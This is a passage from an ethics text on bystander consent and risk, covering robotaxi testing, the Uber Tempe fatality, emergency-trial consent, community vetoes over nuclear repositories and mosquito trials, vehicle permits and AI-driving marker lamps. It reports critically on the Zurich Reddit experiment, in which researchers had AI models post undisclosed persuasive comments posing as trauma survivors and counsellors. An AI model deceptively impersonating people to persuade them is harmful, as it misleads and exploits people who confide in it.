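The volunteers would have faced about the same chance of serious harm as a wheelchair user faces from the robotaxis in the example city, though the harms differ. The panel estimated that between 1.1 and 2.3 in every 10,000 infected people would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The wheelchair user's yearly risk of serious injury is 2 in 10,000. The volunteers would have had to sign a consent form before taking their risk. Human drivers already injured 2 in 100,000 residents a year, so replacing them offsets only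 about a tenth of the wheelchair user's risk. A near-zero limit would therefore keep the fleet away from wheelchair users until the company fixed the software.

Frowe seems right that benefits should matter. A fixed limit on the risk to people outside a trial would rule out a trial that could end an epidemic, even if it exceeded the limit only very slightly. But researchers who want to run a trial will tend to overestimate its benefits, as will a company that wants to launch a fleet of agents, so a limit that depends on the benefits is safe only if somebody else estimates them.

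In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) proposed expert review of contentious trials whose social value depended heavily on circumstances. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, a small group drawn from a national database of experts would judge a trial's merit, recommend precautions and publish its opinion.

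*Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) argues against making ethics boards responsible for protecting bystanders. Boards exist because good scientific design can conflict with treating subjects humanely, and that conflict has led to serious abuses. The article argues that this reason doesn't apply to bystanders, and that almost anybody might count as a bystander if boards had to consider every distant effect of a study. The first argument fits HIV trials, where researchers learn nothing from a participant infecting a partner, but it is much less convincing for a robotaxi company, which may learn the most on the streets where it can hurt the most people. The second concern is fair, though a board could consider only people whom a trial physically endangers.

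### When a robotaxi learns from pedestrians

When a robotaxi takes a passenger home, any danger to a woman on the pavement is a side effect, because the trip would go at least as well without her. But if the company trains future cars on its recordings of her, it is using her to that extent, because recordings of an empty pavement wouldn't show how people step off a kerb.

On an ordinary trip, though, recording her doesn't put her in danger, because the car would have passed just as close with its recorder switched off. She may have a complaint about privacy, but the means principle gives her no veto over the risk, since the company didn't endanger her in order to learn from her.

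The case is different when the company creates the risk in order to learn. Suppose it isn't sure how much room its cars should leave when they pass pedestrians, so it has half the example fleet leave a wide gap and the other half a narrow one, and compares the results. Suppose also that the true risk of serious injury per encounter is one in a billion with the wide gap and two in a billion with the narrow one, and that each half of the fleet has five billion encounters a year.

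Expected injuries with the wide gap: 5 a year.

Expected injuries with the narrow gap: 10 a year.

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of five. The company would have to wait about 2.4 years, and seriously injure about 36 people, before the expected difference was even twice the typical random variation. A sensible company would count near misses instead and stop much sooner. But near misses also involve people, and the test needs pedestrians for the cars to pass. Those exposed to the narrow gap are much more like the volunteer than like his partner. By Walen's reasoning, the company should get their consent, which it can't do on a public street, so it ought to run the comparison in simulation or on a closed track.

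Companies improve their software all the time, so most real cases fall between the ordinary trip and the planned comparison. For example, a car might take a longer route past a school because the engineers want more recordings of children. A useful test is whether anyone faces a risk they wouldn't have faced if the company already had the information it wanted. If so, the company is experimenting on them.

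This version of the test also avoids a perverse result. If any learning turned bystanders into research subjects, a company could avoid that by recording nothing, but its cars would then keep making the same mistakes and hurt more pedestrians.

A software agent can use people in the same way. It might send the stranger in the earlier example one of several differently worded messages so that its owner can learn which gets a reply. The risk to him is small, but the effect on him is no longer incidental, because his reaction is the information the owner wants.

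### Trials on people who cannot answer

Medicine has one well-developed arrangement for using people without asking them. A person whose heart has stopped can't consent to a trial of a better way to restart it, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed such trials under a rule called 21 CFR 50.24. An ethics board has to approve each one, with the agreement of a doctor who isn't otherwise involved, and the main conditions are strict:

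- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- They can't consent because of their condition, researchers must act before a representative can decide for them, and nobody can tell in advance who will need the treatment.
- Taking part could directly benefit the patients, and the risks are reasonable given how ill they are.
- Researchers couldn't practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
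- Researchers try to reach a representative or relative in the time available, so that someone has a chance to object.
- An independent committee monitors the data.

Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits before it begins. After the trial, they must publish the results and describe who took part. They must tell the patient, or someone acting for the patient, about the trial as soon as possible, and either can end the patient's participation.

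As Steel explains, the FDA expects researchers to consider what people tell them in the consultation, but doesn't require them to follow it. Few people are likely to take part. Suppose that 500 residents of a city of a million go to meetings about a trial that later enrols 50 patients. If the patients are no more likely than anyone else to have gone, the chance that even one of them was at a meeting is about 2.5%. Newspapers and radio can reach more people, but somebody who heard about a trial in March may well have forgotten it by the time they're in a car crash in October.

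A trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the mid-2000s shows that an opt-out can give people little real chance to refuse. The trial enrolled about 700 badly injured people in the United States. Residents could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet, but they had to hear about the trial, get a bracelet, and keep it on in case of a serious accident. Several ethicists objected strongly to continuing the trial in hospital, where doctors could have given patients real blood. About 13% of patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 10% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

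Evidence about whether consultation achieves much is poor. Steel cites a 2025 review of earlier reviews of public involvement in health research, which found that studies reported its effects inconsistently. Most of the studies relied on the people involved to say afterwards what difference it had made. Steel still thinks consultation can be worthwhile, mainly when it helps a trial improve people's health.

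A robotaxi company couldn't use this exception as it stands, because pedestrians don't need a robotaxi to survive and on most streets they are able to say no. The rule permits research without consent partly because the research might save the patient. Pedestrians may also end up safer if the cars work, but most of them would have been fine anyway. Independent monitoring and the duty to publish the results carry over best, because neither depends on a person being unable to consent.

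### Whether road testing is research

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its developers hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to prevent false alarms, and had disabled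 the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

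The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Uber was testing systematically, but it could have said that it only wanted to improve its own product. The Common Rule also mostly binds research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so no ethics board had to review the tests. These distinctions make sense for deciding which rules apply, but Herzberg would have been in the same danger if a university had been testing the car for a paper.

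Even under the rule, it isn't clear whether a pedestrian would count as a subject. The OHRP workshop discussed scientists who fit air monitors to tractors and collect no information about the farmers driving them. If the study is about the tractor and the air around it, the farmer is not a human subject. A company could similarly say that it was studying its car. But the rule also covers changes that researchers make to a person's environment for research purposes. A test car on a public road is such a change, and its sensors collect data about the people around it, so the pedestrian has a better claim than the farmer to count as a subject.

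Consent probably could not have protected Herzberg. Nobody knew she would be on that road, and she would not have learned from a general announcement how the software treated people outside crosswalks. But an independent reviewer, even one without special expertise, could have asked what the car would do when somebody crossed there and what would happen if the only operator looked away.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who co-wrote the work on nanomaterials discussed earlier, argues that societies experiment whenever they introduce a technology whose effects they can't fully know beforehand. In 2016, he set out sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly. Several require that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and that those in charge contain and monitor the risks, expand the experiment gradually, and be able and willing to stop. Others require that the people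 exposed be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. He also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for any irreversible harm.

Uber's test clearly fails the condition about other ways of learning, because the company could have used a closed track and a dummy to find out that its software couldn't follow a person pushing a bicycle across a street. The condition about withdrawal is harder for any road test to satisfy, since people can't withdraw from their own streets. If that condition were absolute, it would bring back the individual vetoes that make consent unworkable. It seems more reasonable to read it as requiring alternatives, such as test routes that avoid places people have no choice but to use. Van de Poel's conditions about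 containment and gradual expansion then matter more, because they protect people who will never hear about the experiment.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment in which the people exposed were clearly subjects rather than bystanders, although nobody told them so. For about four months from November 2024, the researchers used AI models to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Their accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The forum had about 3.8 million members and prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

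The experiment compared three kinds of reply. Generic replies responded only to the post. A second kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously persuaded forum members. For the third, personalised kind, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so the reply could be tailored to them. Some comments presented the writer as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters.

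The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule, that people would have behaved differently had they known, and that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. These points are serious, since plenty of psychological research involves some deception, and someone with worse intentions could run the same programme without ever admitting it.

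The moderators replied that people hadn't come to the forum to be experimented on, and that other researchers had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of its discussions. Users had also confided in invented trauma survivors and counsellors. The researchers had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and respect the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After the disclosure, the university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

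Walen's argument is a clearer objection to this experiment than to Uber's test. The researchers couldn't have measured persuasion without people to persuade, so they were using the members who posted. Step 2 of the argument is about substantial risks, and the risk to most members was probably small, but someone who discussed a real assault with a fictional survivor may have been badly hurt. The researchers could also have easily asked for consent by recruiting volunteers who agreed to receive some AI-written replies over several months without knowing which ones, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo.

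Other people read the same threads without posting. The experiment didn't measure their reactions, so by Walen's test they were bystanders. Some may have changed their minds because of a life story that a model invented. Since they left no comment, the researchers had no way to find them and tell them the story was made up.

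## When a community agrees on behalf of its members

The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators to decide on behalf of the whole forum, though they would probably have refused. Cities also make decisions for people who have not individually agreed, and those decisions can be binding, unlike the consultations the FDA requires before emergency trials. If a council or a referendum approves a fleet of robotaxis, the company can say that the community consented. But a resident who voted against the cars may well question whether that counts as her consent.

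### Why a majority might bind the people it outvotes

One answer is that residents have agreed to accept whatever the majority decides, as members of a sailing club do when they join. Simmons, whose conditions for tacit consent the pedestrian's case didn't meet, thinks few citizens have done anything similar, since most were born where they live. He also agrees with John Locke that parents can't bind their children by contract, so even if a city's founders had unanimously accepted majority rule, the next generation would be free to object.

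Another answer is that fairness requires residents who enjoy safer streets to bear their share of the risk. Simmons objects that this holds only for people who willingly accept a benefit, and many people merely receive benefits they would have got whatever they did. A rider who orders a robotaxi has accepted a benefit, but a pedestrian who walks past it has at most received a lower chance of being hit.

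A better answer bases the city's authority on an equal vote rather than on agreement. People who share streets need one set of traffic rules, they disagree about what the rules should be, and a vote gives each of them the same say. Someone who loses the vote can't complain that a company or a dictator made the decision for her, which was the complaint Enoch thought hypothetical consent could never answer. But she still hasn't consented, and she keeps any complaint she had about the risk itself.

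That complaint may be strong. In the example city, the 10,000 wheelchair users have one per cent of the votes. If all of them opposed the fleet and 51 per cent of everyone else supported it, the fleet would still win with 50.5 per cent. The result would be almost no evidence of whether the policy treats wheelchair users fairly.

### Sweden's municipal veto

Sweden needs to keep its spent nuclear fuel away from people for about 100,000 years. SKB, a company that the reactor owners set up to deal with the waste, began by looking for volunteers. A report from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2007) describes how SKB wrote to every municipality and studied possible sites in two northern ones, Storuman and Malå. Each voted no in a local referendum, and SKB left. It then turned to places that already had nuclear plants.

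In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, for its spent fuel repository. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The licensing process* explains that the government could normally permit a nuclear facility only if the municipal council approved. Oskarshamn, where SKB plans to seal the fuel in canisters, approved its part in 2018. Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions (NucNet, 2020). In a local poll earlier that year, 82% of respondents favoured the repository. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* records that some councillors still wondered why the municipality was in such a hurry when the review of a relevant experiment wasn't finished. The government gave permission in January 2022, and SKB expects to start operating the repository in the mid-2030s.

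The two municipalities also negotiated funding for local development. In an agreement signed just before SKB chose the site, SKB and its owners promised support worth up to 2 billion kronor, about $300 million. According to SKB's *Continuing cooperation with two municipalities*, roughly 75% goes to Oskarshamn, which didn't get the repository, and 25% to Östhammar, so SKB didn't simply buy the site. But only a fifth of the total was available before SKB had its licences. If that limit applied equally to Östhammar's share, refusing would have cost the municipality up to 400 million kronor, or about 18,000 kronor for each of its roughly 22,000 residents.

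The veto also has an exception for nuclear waste stores. The government may approve one against a municipality's wishes if the country urgently needs it and there is no better site, or no suitable one in a municipality that would probably accept it. Sweden's 2026 act on nuclear sites, *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar*, keeps this exception, although the government says it should use the power extremely sparingly. It didn't need the power for Forsmark. Still, councillors who know the government can overrule them may settle for the best terms they can get, so their approval is weaker evidence that they want the facility.

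Sweden's parliament can also abolish a veto. In June 2026 it removed the requirement that municipalities consent to uranium mines, Dalton (2026) reports in *Swedish Vote Creates Framework For Uranium Mine Development*.

Finnish law had no such exception when the council of Eurajoki approved a repository in 2000, by 20 votes to 7. The waste company, Posiva, had agreed to rent an old manor house from Eurajoki and to lend the municipality money for a new home for elderly people. Posiva received its operating licence in October 2026. *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the licence as the world's first for a used fuel repository.

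### Consent from indigenous peoples

A Swedish municipality has its veto because parliament granted it. Indigenous peoples, by contrast, claim that they governed their land before the state did and never gave up the right to decide about it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls on states to seek their "free, prior and informed consent" through institutions those peoples choose themselves. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before anyone approves the project, while it can still change.

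Indigenous communities' power to refuse a project is less clear than their right to be consulted. Under Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states are to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent for projects on indigenous land. Many governments read this as a duty to ask for consent, but not to stop the project if the community refuses. Article 29 is stricter about hazardous materials, which nobody should store on indigenous land without consent. But the declaration isn't a treaty, so the power to refuse depends largely on national law or on what the developer has promised.

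Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization promised to build its repository only where the host communities were willing. In 2024 it got agreement from two communities in northwestern Ontario, the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, after their members voted. Ignace's agreement is worth about 170 million Canadian dollars over 80 years. The organisation chose the site that November. The Nation's leaders said their members had agreed to detailed studies but not yet to construction, which the Nation would assess through its own process. Agreeing in stages makes sense when nobody can fully describe the risks at the start.

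But the choice of whom to ask was disputed. The site is outside the township of Ignace, about 40 kilometres away, and another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organisation hadn't accepted it as a host. A developer who can decide whose consent is needed has a reason to pick whoever seems most likely to give it.

A refusal may also be reversed quickly. In January 1995, members of the Mescalero Apache tribe in New Mexico voted against storing spent nuclear fuel for a group of electricity companies. Supporters petitioned for a second vote, and in March the members approved the plan, although the deal later collapsed. People should be free to change their minds, but a procedure favours approval if a refusal can be put to another vote within weeks while an approval leads to a lease lasting decades.

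### Two votes on the same mosquitoes

In August 2016 the FDA cleared a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. The British company Oxitec had given them a gene that kills their offspring, so releasing them should shrink the population of a species that spreads Zika. The district that controls mosquitoes in the Keys planned the trial for Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people near Key West. Many residents of the Keys objected, so the district put the question to voters that November, as the O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University, recounts. It asked Key Haven and the whole of Monroe County separately. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the results:

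| | For the trial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

The trial's supporters won the county by 6,306 votes, a margin nearly ten times the total number of votes cast in Key Haven. Whether "the community" had agreed depended on whether that meant the county or Key Haven. Neither vote was binding, because the decision was up to the district's five elected commissioners. The ballot question in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* does not mention payment.

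Both boundaries make some sense. People in Key Haven would have had the mosquitoes in their gardens, but the whole county stood to gain from a successful trial. The county didn't need to hold the trial in Key Haven, though. Medical Xpress' *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika* (2016) reports that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, expected to hold it elsewhere in the county. Only two precincts had voted against the trial, so it could go ahead somewhere most voters had said yes. The commissioners approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two.

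Goodman also thought that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety. He may have been right, but an official who discounts a "no" vote for this reason should also find out how much the "yes" voters knew. WLRN (2016), a local radio station, reported that a campaign for the trial had put up signs and sent mailers around the Keys.

Moving the trial was a sensible compromise, but the vote became a weaker justification as time passed. Oxitec didn't release its mosquitoes in the Keys until 2021, five years after the vote. By then it was using a different strain, and the district hadn't held another referendum. People who voted for the original strain during a Zika outbreak hadn't necessarily agreed to the new one.

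### People who get no vote

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who has written about nuclear waste, objects that communities willing to take dangerous facilities are often poor, so their agreement may only show that they have few other options. Offering more money doesn't fix this, because people who badly need money find a large sum hardest to refuse.

Yet forbidding poor communities to accept such offers would be patronising and would leave them poorer. It seems better to ask what a community would have to go without if it refused. In Sweden, the waste company SKB reports in a fact sheet that its money helped pay for faster rural broadband and an earlier upgrade to a main road in Östhammar. A municipality might reasonably expect to get those things without hosting a repository.

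Shrader-Frechette also worries about people who don't exist yet. A guardian can consent on a child's behalf, but the decision should serve the child, and a guardian who profits from it is a poor judge of whether it does. People alive today have used the electricity and want to get rid of the waste cheaply, so they are badly placed to speak for whoever lives above it in 3,000 years. She has argued for storing the waste for about a century where people can monitor and retrieve it, so that later generations could choose what to do with it.

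But it would also leave them to guard the waste and pay for moving it, and they haven't agreed to that either. Since somebody has to decide without them, a strict limit on the risk probably protects them better than any claim about what they would accept.

When a city council decides to allow robotaxis, children and commuters from the next town have no vote on the decision. Neither do people who move to the city later, and they may find the policy hard to undo. Clean Cities Campaign's *Whose streets?* (2026) warns that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport. If the bus company then cut its routes and the council regretted its decision ten years later, removing the robotaxis would leave many people with no way to get to work.

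### When a city could agree to robotaxis

These cases suggest that a community's decision can stand in for its members' permission only under certain conditions:

- The boundary takes in most of the people who bear the risk, and somebody other than the developer draws it.
- The community can say no without losing things it should have had anyway.
- Before deciding, people can find out how large the risk is and who bears it.
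- No minority faces a much higher risk than everyone else merely because it lost the vote.
- The community can withdraw its permission if the facts or the technology change.

The boundary is harder to draw for cars than for a repository, because cars move. If each of a city's 200 neighbourhoods had a veto and a 95% chance of accepting the fleet, about ten would refuse. The cars could drive around them, but people on neighbouring streets would then get extra traffic they could not have prevented. A citywide decision avoids most of this problem but makes protecting minorities more important, because wheelchair users will lose any vote that divides them from everyone else.

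A city could deal with this by adopting Morgan-Knapp's rule and approving the fleet only if it leaves no group at greater risk than before. Roger Geffen, then policy director of the charity Cycling UK, warned in *Self-driving vehicles* that pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people could otherwise end up like the walkers in the invented town.

### Permits in California and England

In California, one state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and another, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials, including the fire chief, had strongly objected.

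San Diego is having a similar argument now. According to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the area's buses and trolleys, voted to oppose Waymo expanding without local oversight. Luiza Hatlestad campaigns for a local climate group and is not a neutral observer, but the article also shows how widely the dissatisfaction has spread. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who used to champion Waymo, told the state "Prove it before you deploy it," warning that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency.

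Hatlestad also objects that Waymo has redacted much of the data it must give the commission, including where and for how long its cars stop away from the kerb. Even if San Diego's residents had a vote, they would be voting without knowing how often the cars block bus lanes.

English councils have more power. Under section 85 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a driverless service that resembles a taxi or minicab can't get a permit without the consent of every taxi-licensing authority in whose area it would operate. This part of the Act took effect on 15 May 2026. If an authority doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. Silence also counts as consent for the board members in Simmons's example, but here most of the people at risk may never have heard about the question.

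The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), explains what else the authorities can do. The main differences from California are these:

| | A city in California | A taxi-licensing authority in England |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse a service | None | Yes, within six weeks and with written reasons |
| Who judges the cars' safety | The state | National agencies |
| Say over adding more cars | None | Must consent again |
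| Power to end a service | None | Can only comment when the national agency proposes to do so |

The guidance suggests that English authorities deciding whether to consent consider matters such as bus services, parking and cars that cruise around empty, but it says they don't have to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. A council that consents has therefore made a decision about local transport, and the company shouldn't describe this as the residents' consent to a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury.

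Few licensing committees could evaluate driving software, which is a good reason to leave the testing to national experts. But councillors could decide whether a risk is fairly shared once somebody else had measured it. To do so, they would need separate figures for wheelchair users and other groups. The scheme requires permit holders to report on how they meet the needs of older and disabled people, but these reports focus on passengers, so they are little help to a wheelchair user on the pavement.

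The area under one authority can also be very large. London's licensing authority is Transport for London, which covers about nine million people. A borough can expect to be consulted about traffic if the taxi service would substantially affect its roads, but it cannot veto the service.

The guidance also gives an authority no way to withdraw its consent. Swedish municipalities asked for the right to withdraw theirs for nuclear sites, but the government refused in *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026). A municipality's approval lasts five years, and once the government has adopted a plan for the site, the municipality can't undo it. The government wanted the process to be predictable, which is reasonable when a company will spend decades building something that can't move. A robotaxi company can move its cars to another city, so it needs much less protection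 from a council that changes its mind.

It doesn't follow that every city should have a veto. Californians elect their state government too, and a blind person who lives in one suburb and works in the next loses a lot if either keeps the cars out. The state is clearly the better choice for freeways, which pass through dozens of towns.

### How California took permission back

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo pointed out that the incidents near the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent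 hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. It restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways nationwide in May, after they repeatedly entered closed construction zones, and then brought them back. After the DMV's order, which applied only in California, it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

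This was a good way to withdraw permission in some respects. The DMV acted on the risk without waiting for someone to get hurt. It could restrict the service on one type of road, so it didn't have to choose between tolerating the fault and shutting the whole service down. The bystanders in most danger were probably the road workers, who have to work inside the closure. The DMV could protect them even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked them about driverless cars.

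However, the DMV didn't announce the restriction until 17 November, six days after it took effect. The faults were also unusually easy to see, and a video of the car trying to pass the police spread widely on social media. By contrast, the two injuries to wheelchair users each year in the example city would look like isolated accidents. A regulator would notice the pattern only if it required companies to report injuries to wheelchair users separately. And if San Diego's officials noticed it first, they would have to persuade the state to act.

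### Why a software agent has no town to ask

People in Key Haven could vote on the mosquitoes because everyone knew who lived there. Suppose software agents send 100,000 messages a day to strangers in a country with 10,000 towns. Each day they reach about ten people in each town, which is too few for any council to take an interest, and the ten don't know about each other. It would be even harder to organise a vote among the candidates a recruiter's agent ranks. They may live in a dozen countries, and all they have in common is that the agent looked at their profiles. The group doesn't exist until the agent runs the search, and it changes whenever the recruiter edits the search terms.

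Some online communities have members and rules. The moderators of r/changemyview, for example, could refuse AI comments on behalf of everyone on the forum and ban the accounts that post them, if they could identify those accounts. But Reddit's moderators usually aren't elected, and they have no authority over what an agent does elsewhere with the posts it reads on the forum. If an agent uses a member's old arguments to judge her as a job candidate, the forum's rules will do little to help her.

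Community consent is more promising in a workplace. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council like this could set terms before anyone connected an agent such as OpenClaw to a team's shared workspace. This would meet most of the conditions for community consent, because the colleagues know who belongs to the group, choose their representatives and can renegotiate later. But the council doesn't represent customers or suppliers, whose messages may be in the same workspace.

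For everyone else, the nearest thing to a community is a country, or the European Union. A legislature can regulate agents that contact people in its territory even if their owners live abroad, although it may struggle to enforce the rules. The stranger who receives the messages can vote there, but he is one of millions of voters and his vote also has to reflect his views on taxes and hospitals, so it would be a stretch to say he agreed to hear from an agent because his parliament hadn't banned it. Unlike a pedestrian, he can turn the agent away without affecting his neighbours, so a legislature could help him more by making sure he knows what is writing to him than by deciding on his behalf.

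## Signs, lights and labels on vehicles and robots

Bystanders are easiest to inform about a machine when the machine itself carries the notice, because nobody has to track them down. The notice can come from a lamp on a car, a plate on a delivery robot or a radio transmitter on a drone. But a notice that helps a bystander complain later may be useless in the second before she steps off the kerb.

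### Turquoise lamps

When Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system takes over the driving, small lights at the front, at the rear and in the mirrors glow turquoise. The person behind the wheel may be watching a film. This is Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and alerts the person to take over when those conditions end. At Level 2 the person has to supervise all the time, and at Level 4 nobody has to supervise or be ready to take over.

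The lamp is most useful on a Level 3 car, where a pedestrian may see the driver facing her and conclude that he has seen her and will brake. The lamp shows that the car is driving itself, so his gaze doesn't indicate whether it will brake. On a robotaxi, the empty driver's seat and the roof sensors already make this clear. The lamp doesn't show whether either car has detected her, whether it will stop, or who operates it. It serves only one of the four purposes of notice, adaptation, and does so only slightly.

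The lights are meant for police as well as pedestrians. Mercedes-Benz points out that they let police see whether the person in the driving seat may do something other than drive. A Japanese proposal to the UN's vehicle regulators, summarised in UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists the lights' benefits as social acceptance, easier enforcement and a clear path for emergency vehicles. These aims are worthwhile, but they are separate from preventing collisions with pedestrians.

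The technical model is SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), usually known as J3134. SAE, an engineers' association, first issued it in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a law adopts it. California has adopted it but made the lamps optional. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 480* (2025), an autonomous vehicle "may be equipped" with J3134 lamps from 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, without the change the lamps would have broken a state law that allows only white or yellow lights at the front and red ones at the rear.

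The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, hasn't required the lamps either. Its lighting standard, FMVSS 108, forbids additional lamps that make the required ones less effective. NHTSA has also announced plans to amend the standard for self-driving vehicles without manual controls.

China, by contrast, had too many lamps. The carmaker Li Auto introduced blue lights in 2022 to show that its driver-assistance system was on, and Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that other companies then copied them. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith saw similar lights on Level 2 cars in a Chinese shopping mall. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, he describes a police officer who sees a car with turquoise lamps on and someone asleep inside. If some of these cars drive themselves and others don't, the officer can't tell whether that person should be awake.

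The Chinese industry ministry banned the blue lights on new vehicles from 27 July 2026. On 20 October it published a draft national standard for genuine automated-driving lamps. According to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026), carmakers could fit blue-green lamps only to vehicles with Level 3 or higher systems. The lamps would come on automatically with the system, and the driver couldn't switch them on or off. The Shanghai Securities News, in *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺* (2026), gives 1 January 2028 as the proposed start date. The draft is open for comment until 19 December 2026, so no rule in force yet covers the lamps it would allow.

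The UN's working party on vehicle lighting received the first draft of an international regulation in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour turquoise. The drafting task force, TF AVSR, had earlier listed a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic as an open question. Experts from France and Japan backed lamps visible to people on every side of the car, including pedestrians, at the session where SAE (2025) described its review of J3134.

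Under the UN proposal, the lamps would light up only in countries that require them, and a working draft, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), tentatively lets countries prohibit them. A car's lamps could therefore switch off when it crossed a border, even though software was still driving. California's rule has a similar weakness because it permits the lamps without requiring them. Where lamps are optional, a pedestrian who sees a lit one can tell that software is driving, but she can't assume that a car without one has a human driver.

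A display can also tell a pedestrian what the car is about to do. A Korean research project that ran from 2021 to 2026 tested messages that cars projected for pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the messages cut the time people took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, and everyone chose to cross when the message showed that the car was yielding. People also preferred text to symbols. Such messages help pedestrians adapt far more than a coloured light does, but it is a little worrying that everyone crossed, because somebody who always crosses when one car yields may walk in front of a second car whose driver hasn't seen her. The Chinese draft is more cautious and would ban vehicle lamps from displaying any text except an illuminated logo, as well as glowing patterns that look like faces with expressions.

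### Plates on delivery robots and signals from drones

Delivery robots must display more information about who is responsible for them. Virginia passed the first statewide US law on these robots in 2017, followed by Florida (2017), Texas (2019) and Pennsylvania (2020). The wording varies, but all four laws require a plate or marker with a unique number and the name and contact details of the robot's owner or operator.

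A plate does little more than identify a vehicle or robot. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship delivery robot stopped on the ramp she needed to get back onto the pavement. A plate would not have cleared the ramp, but she knew whose robot it was and complained publicly, and the University of Pittsburgh paused the trial.

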